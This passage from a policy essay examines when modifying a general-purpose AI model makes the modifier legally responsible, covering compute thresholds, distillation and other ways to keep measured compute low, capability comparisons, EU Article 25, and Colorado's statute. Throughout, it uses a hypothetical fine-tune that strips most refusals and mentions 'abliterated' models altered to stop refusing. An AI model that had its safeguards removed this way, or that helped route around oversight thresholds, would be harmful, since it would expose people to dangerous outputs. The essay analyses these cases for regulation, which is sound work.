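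Training methods also improve, so the same number of operations achieves more each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates how fast. It compares the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and finds that this minimum fell about sixtyfold a year, though the figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10^24 the next. If modifications improved equally fast, a modifier who started a year after the original developer could use about 0.6% of the original compute to get the effect of a third of it. This is a rough extrapolation, because the estimate compares finished models, not modifications.

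Small fine-tunes can also weaken a model's safeguards without changing its abilities. Suppose someone fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, as in the earlier compute example. The model scores as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, but it refuses only 10 of 100 dangerous requests, whereas the base model refused 95. (The refusal rates are hypothetical.) The fine-tune took about one five-thousandth of the compute at the EU threshold, and its compute-equivalent gain on every test of ability is 1, meaning no gain. A more accurate measure of ability would therefore not detect this change, and neither does compute.

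### Will modifiers ever reach one third?

For a long time, modifiers would have fallen far short of the one-third threshold. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and everything else that follows pre-training. At that ratio, a modifier who repeated all of a developer's post-training would have used only about 1% of the pre-training compute.

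Reasoning models raised the ratio of post-training to pre-training compute. From around September 2024, according to Epoch AI, tripling post-training compute improved performance at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. The new methods also let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. If a developer started with 100 times as much pre-training as post-training compute, then cut pre-training tenfold and tripled post-training, its post-training compute would rise from 1% to 30% of its pre-training compute.

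Some reasoning models have probably gone further. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training may have accounted for 40% of all the compute used for o1. That would be two thirds of the compute used before post-training, or twice the EU's one-third threshold. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone drove its models' improvement for 18 months. The Commission's guidelines treat all of this as one company's work on its own model, but an outside company that had done the same work on an open-weight model would probably have become a provider.

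Cursor is the clearest case of an outside company going this far. It released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, two months after Composer 2, and again started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went into Cursor's own additional training. The added compute was therefore

85 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.7

times the base model's, or 17 times the EU line. For Composer 2 the added compute was about three times the base model's, if the company's rough figure of one quarter refers to all the training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead describes the base model's share as a quarter of the pre-training. On that reading the total, with reinforcement learning included, would be higher. Even a company that discusses its compute openly can leave outsiders unsure what it has counted.

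The two Composer models also provide some support for using compute to measure change. Cursor nearly doubled the added compute between them, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 61.7% to 69.3%. But Cursor also introduced new training methods and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, so the improvement can't be attributed to compute alone.

Reinforcement learning makes the one-third threshold easier to reach, but a model learns less per operation from it than from pre-training. In pre-training, the model gets a correction on every token. In reinforcement learning on a long task, it may produce a million tokens and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information gained per operation at around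 a millionth of that in pre-training. Information is not the same as useful ability, and developers would not spend so heavily on reinforcement learning if it taught their models little. Still, a company that uses a third of the original compute for reinforcement learning on long tasks may change its model much less, or much more narrowly, than one that uses the same amount for more pre-training.

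The one-third threshold will mostly affect well-funded companies that use large-scale reinforcement learning or continued pre-training. The fine-tunes and adapters that make up most derivatives will stay far below it, regardless of how they change the model.

### Ways around a compute threshold

Compute thresholds also give companies a reason to choose methods that keep their measured compute low. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four of these methods and proposed a remedy for each. They wrote mainly about the EU's AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

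A developer with a model just below a compute threshold can train it further on general data. If the law counts each run separately, the improved model also stays below the threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act now prevent this by adding up the operations from every run, at least when one company does all the training. Pistillo and Villalobos considered such a rule too broad because it also counts the routine fine-tuning that makes a model safer or more helpful. They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one run or several combined.

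The two rules can classify the same model differently. Suppose a company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^25, which is 10.5% of the original. Under SB 53, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. Under the 15% rule, the fine-tuning doesn't count, so the model stays below the threshold. With the 15% rule, companies wouldn't have to record every small run. But the rule measures only general improvement, so it would ignore a fine-tune that weakens refusals along with harmless ones.

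The proposal's rule for adding up several runs would also address a gap in the EU guidelines. If ten companies in turn each trained a model with another 5% of its original compute, the total would pass 15% with the fourth company. The rule determines when the compute counts, but not which of the four companies should be responsible for the model.

A distilled student model can match its teacher with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos describe two related ways to reuse existing models. "Kickstarting" uses trained models as teachers for a new one that may go on to surpass them. In one experiment, the new model needed about a tenth as many steps as a model trained from scratch to reach the same performance. "Reincarnation" reuses earlier reinforcement learning and needs 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier model.

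The most worrying case would be a developer that trains a very large model, keeps it private, and sells a distilled version whose own training compute is below the threshold. SB 53 only partly covers this. Training the larger model would make the company a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer would have to address internal use in its framework, but the distilled model it sold would need no transparency report.

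One proposed remedy is to regulate any student whose teacher is above the threshold. This would close the gap, but it would also cover a small model that had learned only to write product descriptions from a frontier model's examples. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Tenfold is the upper end of the assumed savings, but actual savings vary widely. In the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, some of the best distilled models saved 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5, while another student used a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. A tenfold cut would be too strict for those models and too lenient for that student.

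Hacker and Holweg suggest a more flexible rule, which would presume that a model distilled from one above the threshold has inherited its capabilities unless there is evidence to the contrary. The maker of the product-description model could then show that the model had learned very little. Enforcement would be harder, because a student model's files may not reveal which model was its teacher, and unlabeled text from many models now circulates on the internet. Neither the EU guidelines nor New York's RAISE Act contains such a presumption. The guidelines leave out the teacher's compute, and New York dropped the act's clause on distillation.

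A developer can expand a trained model by adding new, untrained parameters and training the enlarged version, which learns faster than a model trained from scratch. In the studies, this saved 20% to 76% of the training compute. With a 76% saving, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 2.4 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models, possibly to 2 × 10^25.

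**Using more compute for each answer.** Anyone who runs a model can have it produce many answers and keep the best one, or let it reason for longer. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. They would add the equivalent training compute to the model's total. This is the least practical of their remedies because the person running the model decides how much compute to use, often long after its release, and the amount can differ from one question to the next. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that a regulator would struggle to monitor this, and that the cost of each answer should discourage companies from using the technique just to avoid the rules.

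These adjustments all make the operation count a better estimate of ability, but none would detect the fine-tune that weakens refusals, because it adds no ability and doesn't need a loophole.

### Comparing a modified model with its base

A regulator could measure the change itself instead of the compute used to make it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two direct comparisons and a set of substitutes that take fewer resources. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published the study, which was written by outside researchers. It does not represent the Commission's position, but it addresses a question the guidelines leave open, which is how to tell whether a modification below the one-third compute threshold has significantly changed a model.

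Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Testers give both models questions of known difficulty in four broad cognitive domains and record the level that each model reaches in each domain. They then add up the differences:

*d* = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + |*a*₃ − *b*₃| + |*a*₄ − *b*₄|,

where the *a*s are the base model's levels and the *b*s the modified model's. If *d* exceeds a chosen limit, the result counts as a new model.

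Suppose a base model's ability levels are 3, 3, 4 and 2. One modifier raises them to 3.4, 3.3, 4.4 and 2.3, and another raises only the third, from 4 to 5. Adding up the differences gives distances of 1.4 and 1, so the first modification counts as larger. Taking only the largest difference would make the second larger, at 1 against 0.4. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because general-purpose models stand out for their breadth, and because the distances of successive modifications add up as long as each ability keeps moving in the same direction. The largest single difference may matter more for dangerous abilities, since a model needs only one dangerous ability to cause harm.

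The fine-tune that weakens refusals has a distance of about zero either way. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile, which they leave for future work.

Their other direct method compares answers to individual questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

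CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

A result of 1 means the models always choose the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, and a simpler version uses only the chosen answers.

Take 100 general-knowledge questions with four options each. If the base model and the modified one each get 80 right and give the same answer to 98, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for shared right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ for shared wrong ones, or about 0.65. CAPA is then

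(0.98 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.94,

which correctly indicates almost the same model.

A regulator could adapt the measure to the 100 dangerous requests by treating "refuse" as the right answer and "comply" as the wrong one. The base model refused 95 and the modified one 10. If the base model also refused all of those 10, the two models behaved alike on 15 requests, the 10 that both refused and the 5 that neither did. The expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14, and CAPA is

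(0.15 − 0.14) ÷ (1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.01.

On this test, the two models are no more alike than unrelated models. The method can therefore detect the change, but only if the test includes dangerous requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this dependence on the choice of questions a weakness, which is one reason they prefer capability profiles. It would be an advantage for a regulator worried about safeguards, because the regulator could choose the questions.

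Testing every derivative would be expensive, so the study also considers proxies. These include the money, compute and data used in a modification, the variety of the data, and the strength of the change, such as how far the weights moved. Compute does not work as a proxy for every operation. Quantisation uses no training compute but can change a model's behaviour, and its natural proxy is the number of digits left for each weight. Pacchiardi and colleagues also observe that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on which the modifier is doing.

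One proposal is to find proxies by experiment for how much a modification changes a model's capabilities. Researchers would apply one common method, such as adapter training, at different strengths to several models. They would measure how far each model's capability profile moved and see which proxy best predicted the movement. If a proxy proved reliable, a regulator could set a threshold for it. But a proxy calibrated against capabilities would, like the capability profile itself, fail to detect the loss of refusals.

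Pacchiardi and colleagues ran no experiments. They regard setting thresholds as a policy choice and set none. On the effort required, they say only that checking for a significant change may be "moderately burdensome" unless researchers find good proxies. Some of the tests would also help decide whether a model is general-purpose, since the same researchers recommend capability profiles for that decision. The modifier needs access to the base model, which is easy with open weights, but a customer who fine-tunes a closed model may be unable to see the probabilities behind its answers. That customer would have to use the simpler version of CAPA, which its inventors found less informative.

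### Substantial and insubstantial modifications

Hacker and Holweg keep the compute threshold and add a judgement about risk, a combination they call "compute and consequence scanning". Consequence scanning means working through how a modified model could fail and whom it could harm. It draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible faults by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect they are. Under Hacker and Holweg's approach, a modification is substantial if it uses more than a third of the original training compute or if the scan reveals a major new risk, and whoever makes a substantial modification becomes a provider.

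Their classification gives a default answer for each kind of modification:

| Modification | Usual result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions for the model | Insubstantial | Instructions that produce, for example, hate speech |
| Connecting the model to a document store | Insubstantial | Highly sensitive documents, such as nuclear safety data |
| Light fine-tuning | Insubstantial | Biased or risky data, or signs of new harmful behaviour |
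| Fine-tuning with large changes | Substantial | Extensive evidence that the risks are unchanged |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Substantial | Testing that shows a stable risk profile |
| Changing the weights to disable safeguards | Substantial | Convincing measures to reduce the risk |
| Distillation | New model | |

This is the only proposal discussed here that clearly covers the example. If the modifier set out to remove the refusals, the work counts as disabling safeguards and the modifier becomes a provider, however little compute it took. This result also fits the guidelines' general test, under which a significant change in systemic risk can make someone a provider even below the one-third compute threshold.

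A modifier who weakens the refusals by accident is a harder case. A firm might fine-tune the model on its own customer-service records without intending to touch the safeguards. By default this counts as light fine-tuning and so as insubstantial. The firm must still do a scan, but a scan relies largely on foresight, and the records would show nothing alarming. Hacker and Holweg reject any rule that treats small fine-tunes as harmless, because even minimal fine-tuning can change behaviour in unexpected ways. The scan works well for predictable risks but poorly for these unexpected ones, which are their reason for requiring it.

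The default is the opposite for human feedback. A small company that used a few thousand customer ratings to make a chatbot more polite would become a provider unless it could show that the model's risks were unchanged. Under compute thresholds, small modifiers largely avoid having to show this.

Hacker and Holweg propose intermediate duties to replace the present choice between a provider's full obligations and none. Companies that make substantial modifications would assess the risks before release, in proportion to the change. Those that make minor ones would do an internal analysis and keep documentation, but would not have to test the model first. As good practice, Hacker and Holweg also advise companies to run the same tests on the base and modified models and compare the results, which their proposed voluntary repository of base models could make easier. If the tests included dangerous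 requests, they would show whether the modification had accidentally made the model stop refusing them. Under the proposal, however, a firm would have to test before release only if it already had reason to classify its modification as substantial.

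## Software built on a model: when the builder becomes responsible

Many companies that build on a model never change its weights. They write standing instructions, connect the model to documents or other programs, or run it inside an agent. None of this is training, so it doesn't count toward the compute thresholds. SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for a copy combined with other software. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the model's provider keeps the duties for the model, and the company that builds a product on it takes on the duties for the AI system.

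How strict those duties are depends on what the system is for. Builders of most systems have light duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act reserves its strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as the medical devices law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to check the product.

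The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, allow for human oversight and make it accurate and robust. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements.

### Article 25 and substantial modification

A company that develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name is the provider in the ordinary way. Article 25 extends the role to importers, distributors, deployers (organisations that use a system in their work) and any other third party that does one of the following:

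- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital group that sells another company's triage tool under its own name becomes the provider, even if it makes no technical changes to the tool, though the two companies can divide the obligations differently by contract.

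Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on the market or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The definition does not mention compute. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, although under the Commission's Blue Guide the provider need not repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

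Because the definition excludes planned changes, a provider can save itself work later by describing more of them at the start. Under Article 43(4), the exclusion also covers systems that keep learning from their users, provided they stay within limits the provider set in advance.

### A chatbot that becomes a triage tool

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot built on its own model, which has 70 billion parameters and took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A hospital supplier licenses the chatbot, writes a page of instructions for it and sells the result to emergency departments. There, the chatbot asks arriving patients about their symptoms, gives each patient an urgency level and puts them in order for the nurses.

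The supplier has not trained or altered the model. But it has changed the chatbot's purpose to emergency triage, a use listed in Annex III, and so has become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot company is no longer the provider of that system but remains the provider of the model. If the supplier had connected its software directly to the model rather than through the chatbot, it would have developed its own high-risk system, with the same duties.

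*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, reaches the same conclusion about a company that uses a prompt template to make a general chatbot rank job applicants. Schnurr writes that the new purpose, rather than any technical change, triggers the duties.

A year later, the supplier fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of old triage records. This uses far less compute than the one-third threshold, so by that measure the supplier is still not a provider of the model. But it was already the provider of the system, so it has to work out whether the fine-tuning is a substantial modification. If the tool is now more accurate for elderly patients and less accurate for children, its compliance with the accuracy requirements has probably changed, and the supplier needs a new assessment unless it planned for this in the first one.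 Adding an instruction, for example to treat chest pain in young adults as less urgent, could have the same legal effect without any training.

The table varies the purpose and the compute independently to separate the two questions. The alternative purpose is drafting appointment letters, which is not a high-risk use.

| What the supplier does | Added compute | Provider of a new model? | Provider of a high-risk system? |
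|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, for letters | None | No | No |
| Instructions only, for triage | None | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens, for letters | 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens, for triage | 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP | No | Yes |
| Training on 6 trillion more tokens, for letters | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP (40%) | Yes | No |

The supplier might try to avoid the last column by having the tool do less. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A tool that summarised what patients had said and left the urgency level to a nurse might qualify. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that it could be narrower than many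 providers expect. It also applies only to Annex III, so it would not help if the tool were high-risk as a medical device.

### Systems that change after release

The triage example is easy because the supplier chose a new purpose and advertised it. Schnurr's paper is mostly about harder cases, in which a system drifts or several people each make a small change to it.

In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a high-risk tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. Schnurr then considers more limited changes separately. The department might only extend the tool to every job the company advertises, retrain it each year on the latest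 applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's own settings menu. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, while the retailer does nothing. Each of these could change who gets a job, and whether any of them is substantial depends largely on what the vendor wrote in the first assessment.

The risk from a chain of AI systems can change even when no system in it has undergone a substantial modification. Suppose a hospital uses system A to estimate a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and system C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The vendor of A recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and makes it more accurate. But B and C have not changed and were built around the old scores, so C may now miss patients who are getting worse. CERRE observes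 that it is not obvious where in such a chain the modification lies or who should answer for it.

General-purpose systems are difficult for a different reason: Article 3(23) compares a system with the version its provider assessed, and a general chatbot has never had a conformity assessment. Suppose a hospital gives all its staff a chatbot for writing emails, and some nurses start asking it which patient to see first. The chatbot is now doing triage, though no manager decided that it should. If that were enough to trigger Article 25, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems. Otherwise, a hospital could get a triage tool without any of the duties by never officially adopting one.

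Agents make this worse because they may carry out a high-risk task as a step towards another goal. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That helps decide whether such an arrangement is high-risk, but not which of the companies involved is the provider.

Schnurr wants the AI Office to publish lists of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does, and to keep routine updates outside the rule. Large technology companies would welcome this. CERRE's members, which include Apple and Microsoft, gave input to the series in which the paper appeared. Schnurr also suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, which these companies might like less. The EU's guidelines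 on models have no such check for successive modifications by different companies.

### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A simple way for a company to avoid becoming a model provider is to get the behaviour it wants through instructions, search and tools, and leave the weights unchanged. Prompting never counts towards a compute threshold, however much it changes the results, but fine-tuning always does, and a cautious lawyer may not be sure how much. Under the EU's fallback threshold for models of unknown training compute, or the broad reading of California's SB 53, a fairly small fine-tune could bring new duties.

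The rules may therefore push companies towards prompting even where fine-tuning would work better. A triage supplier might get more consistent results by training the model on a hospital's protocols than by pasting them into every conversation. The effect on safety could be good or bad, since prompting may give less consistent results but leaves the model's safety training in place, while fine-tuning can accidentally weaken its refusals.

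The incentive to prompt a model rather than fine-tune it is weaker than it looks, though, because most fine-tunes fall far below the one-third compute threshold, and prompting is already cheaper and easier to undo. Prompting also gives a company no advantage under the high-risk rules, since Schnurr's list of changes that may affect compliance includes revised instructions and agent software as well as fine-tuning. Only companies that plan training runs near the threshold, or that use closed models whose compute they cannot estimate, have a real reason to choose prompting to avoid it.

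### Where the model ends and the system begins

The choice between prompting and fine-tuning matters legally only because the Act regulates models and systems separately. Yet the Act never defines the term "AI model" on its own. Sun and colleagues found about twice as many definitions of AI systems as of AI models in the documents they reviewed. They define a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and treat everything added to it, including the interface, as part of the system.

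Under this definition, the supplier's page of triage instructions is part of the system, and the supplier's fine-tuning changes the model. An adapter would presumably be part of the model even if the supplier ships it as a separate file, because it consists of trained parameters. The boundary is fairly easy to apply, since someone can usually check whether training produced a component.

Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the software built on it. In China, a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that the app's own components had led the model to produce the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model behind it, and lifted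 the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy did not change the model, which may still have contained the data.

The definition determines which set of rules applies to a change, but not how much the change matters. A few lines of instructions turned a chatbot into a triage tool, while a long training run may only improve its spelling.

### What the model's developer owes the builder

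The triage supplier must document a system whose most important component it did not make. Article 53(1)(b) therefore requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum: the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence and training data, and the technical means of integrating it. Annex XII does not list test results, so the supplier may have to measure for itself how often the model misjudges symptoms.

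A supplier that builds on a free and open-source model has no right to this information unless the model poses systemic risk. The supplier can at least download the weights and test them.

Article 25 adds duties between the companies in the chain. The Digital Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), made these duties more specific in July. When someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the initial provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. These requirements settle part of what Schnurr had asked the AI Office to clarify a month earlier.

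The initial provider can avoid all of this by clearly forbidding customers to turn its system into a high-risk one. The chatbot company in the example could do this with a sentence in its terms of use. The supplier would then be breaking those terms and would have to pass a conformity assessment without the company's help.

Article 25(4) may still oblige the chatbot company to cooperate. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. CERRE noted that this paragraph has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. The Omnibus did not add one, and it put AI models on the list of parts. The paragraph exempts open-source tools and components, but not open-source general-purpose models. Read literally, it might require the developer of a popular open-weight model to have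 a written agreement with every company that puts the model in a high-risk product, including companies the developer has never heard of.

If the model's provider does not provide the information it owes, the supplier can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). The complaint must give reasons, describe the facts and identify the provisions the provider has allegedly broken. Only companies that build systems have this right, so a hospital that merely uses the triage tool would have to complain to a national authority under Article 85.

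The supplier may also have to deal with two regulators. The Commission supervises the model, and a national authority normally supervises the triage tool. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises both if the same corporate group makes the model and the system, unless the system is a product, such as a medical device, covered by one of the Annex I laws.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The Omnibus postponed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed, so companies should not expect another extension if the standards are late again.

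Article 25 is among the postponed provisions, so the triage supplier has no high-risk duties under the AI Act until December 2027, although medical-device law may already apply to it. The duties of model providers, including Article 53(1)(b), have applied since August 2025. For now, a company that adds 40% more training to a model so that it writes better letters has more obligations under the Act than the triage supplier.

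Systems that reach the market before the deadline come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must eventually comply even without a change. One sale before the deadline is enough to protect later copies of the same type and model. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early and then alter as little as possible.

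That may be hard for a supplier that depends on a closed model. When the model company retires the old version, the supplier has to switch to a new one, and a regulator might consider the switch a significant change in design. The Omnibus does not explain how "significant" changes in design relate to "substantial" modifications under Article 3(23).

### Colorado's test

Colorado's 2024 AI statute also treated anyone who made an "intentional and substantial modification" to an AI system as its developer. A change met that test if it created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, replaced that statute.

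The new law keeps the phrase "intentional and substantial modification" but now defines it as a deliberate change that materially alters a system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. Anyone who modifies a system in this way, so that it materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or health care, becomes a developer. The company that made the original is not a developer if an unaffiliated person changed the system's use. Colorado has moved from a test of risk to a test of purpose, much like the last of the three routes in Article 25.

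A developer in Colorado has lighter duties than a provider in the EU. It must tell the businesses that use its system about the intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and notify them of material updates, but it does not need a conformity assessment. The law largely exempts health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, their contractors, and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. It would probably not cover the triage tool, but it would cover the tool that ranks job applicants.

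The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The lawsuit was originally over the 2024 statute. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, the federal government joined the case, and xAI had 28 days after the repeal to extend its complaint to the new law.

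## What original developers can be required to do about later modifications

Most people who fine-tune a model stay far below every compute threshold, and the EU's high-risk rules apply only to those who build for certain uses. Lawmakers can require either the original developer or the modifier to prevent small fine-tunes from making a model more dangerous, or they can leave the matter to guidance and the courts. Williams and colleagues compare these three options for the EU and the UK.

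### Three places to put the duty

A regulator with power over modifiers could act directly against the person who made a dangerous change. Well-meaning modifiers would also know what the law expects of them, such as testing the modified model for new dangerous abilities. Even a registration requirement alone would help regulators learn who modifies models and how.

The main objection to regulating modifiers is that there are so many of them. When Williams and colleagues wrote, Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Compliance costs a startup proportionally more than a large company, some modifiers would ignore the rules, and no regulator could check everyone. Many modifiers would also know too little about the base model to comply.

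Original developers are fewer and richer than the people who modify their models, and they know the models better. Many already monitor customers, limit fine-tuning and leave a safety margin when they test a model's abilities, so a law could require every company to do the same. But the regulator would have no power over a modifier who got past the safeguards. A company might also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the company to do. And a developer that is responsible for other people's changes has a reason to forbid all changes, or to store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that it monitored their use.

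The third option adds no new regulation. Governments would publish voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness, applies to modifiers. Courts can deal with dangers that legislators did not foresee, and governments can test a requirement as guidance before making it compulsory. However, victims would struggle to prove that a company was careless because they could not examine its model, and courts develop new doctrine slowly. Companies can also use indemnities to shift the cost of liability among themselves, and thousands of small modifiers may never read the guidance.

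Williams and colleagues recommend combining the options in stages. Governments should issue guidance for original developers and modifiers now. Any regulation of original developers should require them to identify modifications that would raise risk to an unacceptable level, and to guard against those changes where feasible. Meanwhile, governments should investigate harm involving AI models, and add duties for a few modifiers if modified models cause enough of that harm.

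Williams and colleagues found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", partly because press reports rarely mention whether anyone had modified the model. This scarcity supports their caution about regulating modifiers now, but it doesn't show that modifications are safe.

### Picking out a few modifiers

Any single criterion for choosing which modifiers to regulate has an obvious flaw. The number of employees is easy to check but is a poor indicator of risk. A criterion based on compute misses fine-tuning that removes safeguards with little compute. Testing the modified model's abilities is a better guide, but nobody can do this until the modification is finished.

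The proposal from Williams and colleagues therefore combines several criteria:

1. The base model must itself be subject to regulation. If it isn't, the modifier has no duties.
2. A modifier who intentionally or knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards has duties.
3. So does a modifier who has other reasons to believe that the change could have made the risk unacceptable. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability on tasks in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute.

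These modifiers would have to register, describe the change and explain how they intend to use the model. They would also have to show that the risk is still acceptable, or that they have reduced it, for instance by adding safeguards. The compute figure might start at 10% of the threshold for regulating original developers. With the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that would be 10^24 FLOP, or about 2,400 times the compute needed to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens.

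Someone who deliberately trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests would meet the second criterion, however little compute they used. A firm that accidentally weakens the refusals while training on its customer-service records would not meet it unless the firm tested the model and discovered the problem. The firm would then have reason to believe that the risk had risen and would have to register, so the rule would place a heavier burden on careful firms than on careless ones.

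Original developers could try to fix this by warning that any fine-tuning may weaken refusals. But then every modifier who read the warning might have duties, including the thousands of small modifiers the rule was meant to spare.

People who plan to misuse a model are also unlikely to register. The duty would be more useful against those who publish altered models openly. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to stop them refusing requests.

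### Drugs, aircraft and explosives

Regulators in other industries have long dealt with people who change or pass on someone else's product. A generic drug maker must show that its drug has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength as the original. In the EU and UK, a manufacturer can make a minor change to a licensed drug by notifying the regulator, but needs approval before making a major one.

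Aviation has a similar system. A company that wants to fit fuel-saving winglets to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate and must show how the winglets affect the safety of the whole aircraft. If it redesigns something fundamental, such as the flight control software, the authorities may treat the result as a new aircraft.

In both industries, the duty falls on the modifier and is stricter the more the change could affect safety. Chemical regulators put more of the burden on suppliers. Under EU law, a company that sells chemicals that can be made into bombs, such as ammonium nitrate, must verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and must report suspicious purchases. In the United States, makers of food additives must print directions for safe use on the label.

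Williams and colleagues take the idea that small modifications need little or no oversight and large ones need a full re-evaluation from the drug and aircraft industries. They take the idea of vetting customers from the chemical industry. Both ideas would be easier to apply to closed models, because the original developer deals with every customer.

The comparison with drugs, aircraft and ammonium nitrate is weaker for open-weight models. Regulators approve a drug or an aircraft before anyone sells it, which gives the modifier an agreed baseline to match. Neither the EU nor California approves AI models before release. A seller of ammonium nitrate can also refuse a suspicious buyer, but anyone who has downloaded a model can give away any number of copies.

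### What a developer can do before and after release

An original developer can test its model with the changes a modifier might make, such as removing the refusals, fine-tuning on dangerous material and connecting the model to agent software, and measure what the changed model can do. The developer can also leave a safety margin for techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

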